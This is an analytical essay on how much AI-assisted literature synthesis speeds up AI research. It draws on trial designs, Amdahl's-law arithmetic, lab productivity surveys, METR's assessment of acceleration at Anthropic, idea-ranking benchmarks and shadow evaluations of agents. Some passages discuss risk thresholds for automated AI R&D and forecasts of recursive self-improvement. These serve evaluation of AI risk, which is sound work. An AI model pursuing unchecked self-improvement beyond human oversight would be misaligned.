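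The same thing can easily happen with literature reviews. Using the invented figures again, suppose a researcher asks for five AI reviews and checks every claim. This takes 50 hours instead of 100, which is twice as fast. But without AI, the researcher would have written only the one review the project needed, in 20 hours. AI has therefore added 30 hours of work, which is worthwhile only if the other four reviews improve a decision.

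The survey covers AI tools in general, not literature reviews, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew how far earlier estimates had been from the measurements. The survey's medians are therefore better evidence that gains in speed and value differ than of the size of either gain.

### A trial that would measure the gain

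A randomised trial would replace these estimates with measurements. For AI research, it could work like this:

1. Collect decisions that researchers actually face, such as whether an idea is new, which benchmark to use or which of two training methods to try first. Match the questions in pairs of similar difficulty.
2. For each pair, choose at random which question a researcher answers with AI and which without. Randomise the order too, and allow ordinary search tools in both conditions.
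3. Record all the time spent on each question, including prompting, reading, checking and correcting.
4. Ask for a short synthesis and a decision, with reasons.
5. Have experts grade the decisions without knowing which ones involved AI. A separate group, also blind to the condition, grades the texts.
6. A few weeks later, test what the researchers remember and understand.

A well-written synthesis can still lead to a bad decision, so different experts should grade each. Experts who graded both might give a poor decision too much credit because the text was good. Some questions should have answers that the organisers can verify, such as whether an earlier paper tried the same idea.

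A trial that is large enough to measure time savings may still be much too small to detect a change in the quality of researchers' decisions. A twofold difference in time would probably show up with a few dozen researchers. But suppose researchers make sound decisions 80% of the time without AI and 70% with it. The trial would need about 290 independent decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. A small trial could therefore show a large time saving and "no significant effect" on decisions even if AI made those decisions noticeably worse.

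The time saved may also change with practice, as researchers learn to write better prompts or start checking less because they trust the system more. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) looks for trials in which some people make a series of decisions with an algorithm's help and others without it. Adding two such groups to the trial would show whether the time saved grows or shrinks with use.

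No trial of this kind with AI researchers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though a small one would be easy to miss. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research led by AI agents, describes a "controlled-evaluation gap" and relies on figures from programming and customer support instead. But large experiments on researchers are possible. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) began with 34,340 manuscripts and randomised which received AI feedback, but it tested comments on drafts, not literature reviews.

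The closest design is in medicine. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe CESAR, a project of the Cochrane network, which specialises in systematic reviews. CESAR compares several AI review tools with one shared control group, and can add or drop tools without starting again. AI research could use the same design, since the model in an ordinary trial might be out of date before the trial ends. But METR notes that trials could cost more as AI improves, because the control group will need more and more extra effort to do the same tasks without it.

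### Breadth and understanding

Reading papers takes a long time, but it is also how researchers learn a field. *Writing literature reviews with AI* describes this as a paradox, because AI was supposed to reduce the reading, but a researcher needs the expertise gained from reading to produce a good AI-assisted review. One of the project's four researchers knew of a relevant theory outside the mainstream and didn't mention it, to see whether the AI-assisted process would find it. It didn't, and the edited review included the theory only because that researcher added it.

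The climate scientists also relied on what they already knew. They contradicted the AI draft's claim of "full scientific consensus" that the Atlantic currents were weakening, and they lowered the report's confidence that humans were causing the weakening from medium to low. Someone who had learned the subject from the draft would probably have kept both statements.

However, AI lets researchers cover far more literature. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), an essay on AI agents in social science, estimates that a person needs two to three weeks to read and synthesise 100 to 200 papers. It describes an AI tool that searches a library of 20,000 items in seconds and writes a synthesis in under ten minutes. The essay also warns that "coverage is not comprehension". But researchers would often otherwise read nothing from a neighbouring field, so they can learn from even a shallow synthesis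 that a relevant method exists.

Researchers gain the most breadth in the fields where they are least able to spot errors. A sensible compromise is to use AI to explore unfamiliar fields and choose what to read, then read the papers that a decision depends on. The climate project worked somewhat like this. The scientists kept most of the ideas in the AI draft, but 58% of the sentences in the final report had no counterpart in the draft. They raised the number of references from 26 to 79 before cutting it to 67. Four of the 13 scientists thought the draft had anchored their thinking, and three disagreed.

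The right balance also depends on the reader. A PhD student's first literature review is partly training, so a faster review that teaches less could leave the student worse off. The lost learning matters much less for an experienced researcher who only needs to know whether an idea is new.

None of these studies tested what people knew afterwards, so the loss of understanding is plausible but unmeasured. The trial's follow-up test could measure it by counting how many planted errors each group finds in a new AI-written synthesis on the same subject.

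## What better synthesis would do for the pace of AI research

Suppose, for illustration, that AI researchers spend 15% of their time finding, reading and combining earlier work. If AI made that part ten times faster, research that took 100 hours would take 86.5 (85 hours of other work and 1.5 hours of synthesis), which is about 1.16 times faster overall. Even instant synthesis would leave the other 85 hours, so the speed-up could not exceed 100 ÷ 85, or about 1.18 times.

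Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much faster a program will run if they improve one part of it:

- Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s), where p is the part's share of the time and s is how many times faster it becomes

| Share of time on synthesis | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 15% | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
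| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |

In the invented example of a 20-hour review, checking every claim reduced the speedup from twenty times to two. If reviewing takes 15% of research time, skipping the checks makes research overall only about 8% faster than doing them. That gain isn't worth it if an error the checks would have caught sends a project in the wrong direction.

The calculation also assumes that synthesis has no effect on the other 85 hours, but the main reason to read the literature is to spend those hours better. If better synthesis let researchers skip a tenth of the other work, because somebody had already run the experiment or published results ruled the idea out, the total would fall to 78 hours and the speed-up would rise from 1.16 to 1.28. But a synthesis can also recommend research that has already been done, as Claude's review of food systems did. If errors like that added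 a tenth to the other work instead, the total would be 95 hours, which would remove most of the gain.

A good synthesis might also lead a team to a project worth twice as much, which would double the value of its work without saving any time. Counting hours does not capture this gain, or the difference between speed and value in METR's survey.

### OpenAI's research intern

The companies that build the leading models have the most direct evidence of how much AI speeds up their research. In a post titled *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

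In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time was below the human total. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices.

These figures measure effort, so they can't show how much faster research is going. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed search presumably counts as a full workday. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too.

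The post has almost nothing on literature work. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The analysis phase includes "external work" alongside the company's own experiments and models, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for external work.

OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or pause a system. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning also made up a "minimal fraction" of what the agents wrote, but on its own this is weak evidence that people make the decisions, because plans are much shorter than code.

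One of the clearest gains came from using agents to find faults in research infrastructure, which a literature review can't help with. OpenAI staff report that agents are excellent at this. Several of the company's teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

### Anthropic's surveys and the replies

Anthropic asked 16 of its employees to estimate how much Claude Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity. The mean estimate was a 152% increase, or about two and a half times as much output as without it. In a group of 16, a single answer of 800% would account for 50 of those percentage points.

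METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6 and concluded that its survey results were little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing, and had found in its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

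Anthropic's next figure was higher. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, objected that outsiders couldn't tell what Anthropic meant by this or how seriously it had run the survey. "Four times more productive" could mean at least three things:

- **Serial labour acceleration:** without AI, everyone would have to work four times faster for the company to do as well.
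- **Parallel labour acceleration:** without AI, the company would need four times as many people of the same quality.
- **Current work acceleration:** without AI, last week's tasks would have taken four times as long.

The same number means much less in the second and third senses. Extra people can't speed up steps that have to happen in order, and last week's tasks may include some that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that serial acceleration was about 1.55 times. If it came to believe that serial acceleration was fourfold, it would shorten its forecast for the full automation of coding from about four years to about 1.3.

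Redwood also gives a rough formula for converting faster staff into faster AI progress:

- Speed of AI R&D = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45
- Speed of AI progress = ⅔ × speed of AI R&D + ⅓

The last third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. A fourfold labour acceleration with the same computing power makes R&D about 2.15 times faster and AI progress about 1.75 times faster. Doubling the pace of AI progress takes a labour acceleration of about 5.3 times. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, which Redwood found very hard to believe.

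The same formula gives the value of the gains from synthesis. In the last two rows, we assume that skipped or wasted work changes the computing power needed by the same proportion.

| What changes | Researchers' speed | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis is ten times faster | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| It is ten times faster, and researchers skip a tenth of the other work | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| It is ten times faster, but errors add a tenth to the other work | 1.05 | 0.99 |

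Tenfold faster synthesis by itself speeds up AI progress by about 6%. Skipping a tenth of the other work more than doubles that gain, because a skipped experiment frees computers as well as people. In the last row, AI progress slows down slightly even though researchers finish their reading ten times faster. Redwood's exponents are guesses, so the exact figures mean little, but the three cases rank in the same order under the other exponents Redwood considers plausible.

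### What eight times as much code implies

Surveys aren't the only way to estimate the gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day as before, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa of METR worked out in July how large the true gain might be. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them. (Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.)

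Kwa's simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else:

- Researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time on code) = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Eight times as much code may be worth very little without more of the thinking that goes with it. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with different elasticities, each time working out what must have happened for code output to rise eightfold.

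| Elasticity | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved time out of coding, so coding must have become far faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they will have moved time into coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough.

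At an elasticity of zero, each unit of code needs a fixed amount of other work. A researcher who used to spend half their time on code could at most double their code output, however fast coding became. An eightfold increase rules out an elasticity of zero if the new lines are comparable in value to the old ones.

Amdahl's law assumes an elasticity of zero, so its ceiling of 1.18 no longer holds if researchers respond to faster synthesis by doing more of it, for example by checking every idea against the literature instead of only the big ones. In Kwa's model, making 15% of the work ten times faster makes the whole 1.24 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.41 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity for synthesis. The model also assumes that the extra syntheses are as good as the old ones.

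Kwa's main worry about the estimate is that AI writes longer code for the same result. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with AI as without it. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, the researcher speed-up is then between 1.84 and 2.08 times. Researchers may also be producing things of little value, or writing code because it has become fun. Kwa settles on a speed-up of about 2.5 times.

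This estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement in its April system card that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace, because overall pace also depends on computing power. With Redwood's exponents, making researchers 2.83 times faster makes R&D only 1.77 times faster. In the same system card, as Kwa quotes it, Anthropic described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

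### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about 15 interviews with staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

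The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

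If AI caused four-fifths of the extra pace, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Redwood's formula, that would take a labour acceleration of about 3.8 times, close to the fourfold figure Redwood had doubted. The comparison is loose, because Redwood was writing about an earlier model and a benchmark index measures something narrower than AI progress in general. But it makes Redwood's guess of 1.55 look low for late 2026.

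Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, however, gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

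A doubling matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its newest system card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again treats the threshold for automated research as not reached. Mowshowitz disputes that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), citing METR's estimate.

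The card is more informative about literature work. In an exercise with teams of biologists, Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 "highly capable of supporting literature review" but poorly calibrated about what was new and which technical details mattered. The model could find papers, but it misjudged the state of the field. It cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

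### Choosing between ideas

Two recent tests measure whether models can tell good research ideas from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their preferences agreed only 53% of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only the preferences they felt strongly about.

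For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing, although both were among the best models at general agent work.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be ten points too high or too low, so Fable 5's result is reasonable evidence that it did worse than the researchers but weak evidence that it did better than chance.

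Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the researchers 69% of the time. If those 74 are part of the 92, it agreed with them on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it, even though a direct answer may not be worth a month of somebody's work.

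*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and then ran the experiments they proposed. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model working alone proposed five small experiments, and so did a team of copies of the same model. Both the single models and the teams predicted whether each of their experiments would reach a threshold they had set, and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Other AI agents then tried to carry out all 415 proposed experiments.

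AI judges rated 194 of the 415 as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models often had the same idea. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same check first, whether working alone or in teams.

The models were worse at choosing between their experiments than at producing them. Their top choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the model had written down first.

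For synthesis, the most important result is that the agents' extra reading didn't measurably improve their predictions. Before predicting, the agents had searched the literature and could read the paper's code. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, predicted about as accurately. Seven papers are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and Kanke deliberately chose papers too new to have much follow-up work. The judges were also AI models, and two of them were among the six models tested. Even so, this is one of the few direct tests of whether an agent's reading improves its predictions.

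### Handing over a whole project

A researcher with a good idea still has to notice when an experiment is too weak or an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this, using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then graded the result as conference reviewers.

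One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given new data that no longer resemble the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model credits, computing power for experiments and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the study's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

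The agents' literature reviews impressed the reviewers, and the agents' first ideas resembled the authors' early approaches. But the agents made little use of what they had read. Their papers cited 16 and 36 works, compared with 52 and 69 in the originals. The agent that wrote the second paper spent six days on work that its reviewer thought largely repeated one earlier study and covered a fraction of another.

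The agents also gave up on their ideas too early. The agent working on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the results were poor. David Africa, who co-wrote the first paper, said one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting". The other agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data, failed, and argued that no such method could work. Singha Roy and colleagues found the same overgeneralising in AI-written reports, but here the agent based a whole paper on it.

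Lack of information doesn't explain this, because the agents had AI reviewers that pointed out many of the problems the human experts later raised. In about fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half their credits unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding software. The model found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in similar ways, and it used up its credits in just over two days.

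Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Even allowing for all this, scores of 1 and 2 don't look close to success, but newer models might do better. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't use Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

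### Is judgement the remaining limit?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as evidence that AI research is already speeding up and doesn't need expert-level synthesis to keep doing so. Mowshowitz points to the doubled pace and the lack of any clear bottleneck, and notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away.

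The past year makes it hard to dispute that a large speed-up is possible without expert-level knowledge of the field. Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks roughly doubled, even though the research suggestions in AI drafts were still weak and OpenAI's agents did hardly any high-level planning.

Judgement might also matter less than it used to, because when experiments need little compute, trying everything can replace a lot of reading. Each of Kanke's experiments had at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor. A team that can run all five doesn't need to know in advance which is best.

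The opposing view is that this works only where tests are cheap and success is easy to recognise. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies were strong where progress is easy to verify and much weaker where a task needs strategic judgement. A team can't try five large training runs to see what happens, so somebody has to choose well beforehand. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

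METR's doubled pace doesn't refute this, because it applies to well-specified tasks, where judgement about the field matters least. Kirgis and colleagues also concede that faster AI progress may not require agents to do the open-ended research that theirs failed at. Both views fit the evidence so far, but they predict different outcomes over the next year or two.

If research can keep accelerating without better judgement, Anthropic's index should rise even faster in 2027, and scores on tests like TASTE should be largely unrelated to the rise. Agents could keep failing shadow evaluations while the models they help to build improve at a record pace. Better synthesis would then speed research up only slightly, perhaps by the 6% from Redwood's formula, because researchers would learn more from running another experiment than from reading another review.

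If judgement is the limit, the acceleration should level off as coding and routine experiments approach their maximum speed. Scores on tasks with clear answers should rise much faster than success on open-ended research. The share of researchers' time spent choosing projects and interpreting results should also grow, which companies could measure now by asking staff to keep time logs.

In that case synthesis would matter much more than in the first calculation. Suppose everything else in research becomes ten times faster and synthesis stays at its current speed. The original 100 hours fall to 23.5, of which synthesis takes 15, or 64%. Making synthesis ten times faster at that point would make research as a whole 2.35 times faster, instead of 1.16 times.

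But that assumes the faster syntheses are good enough to act on, and finding the literature may not be what limits agents. Evaluators could test this by repeating the shadow evaluations with two groups of agents, one working from its own literature review and the other from a synthesis by an expert in the field. If the second group did much better, improving AI synthesis would be a direct way to improve AI research. The runs so far suggest a smaller difference. The agents already had literature reviews that impressed the experts and AI reviews that identified many of their mistakes, but they changed very little in response.
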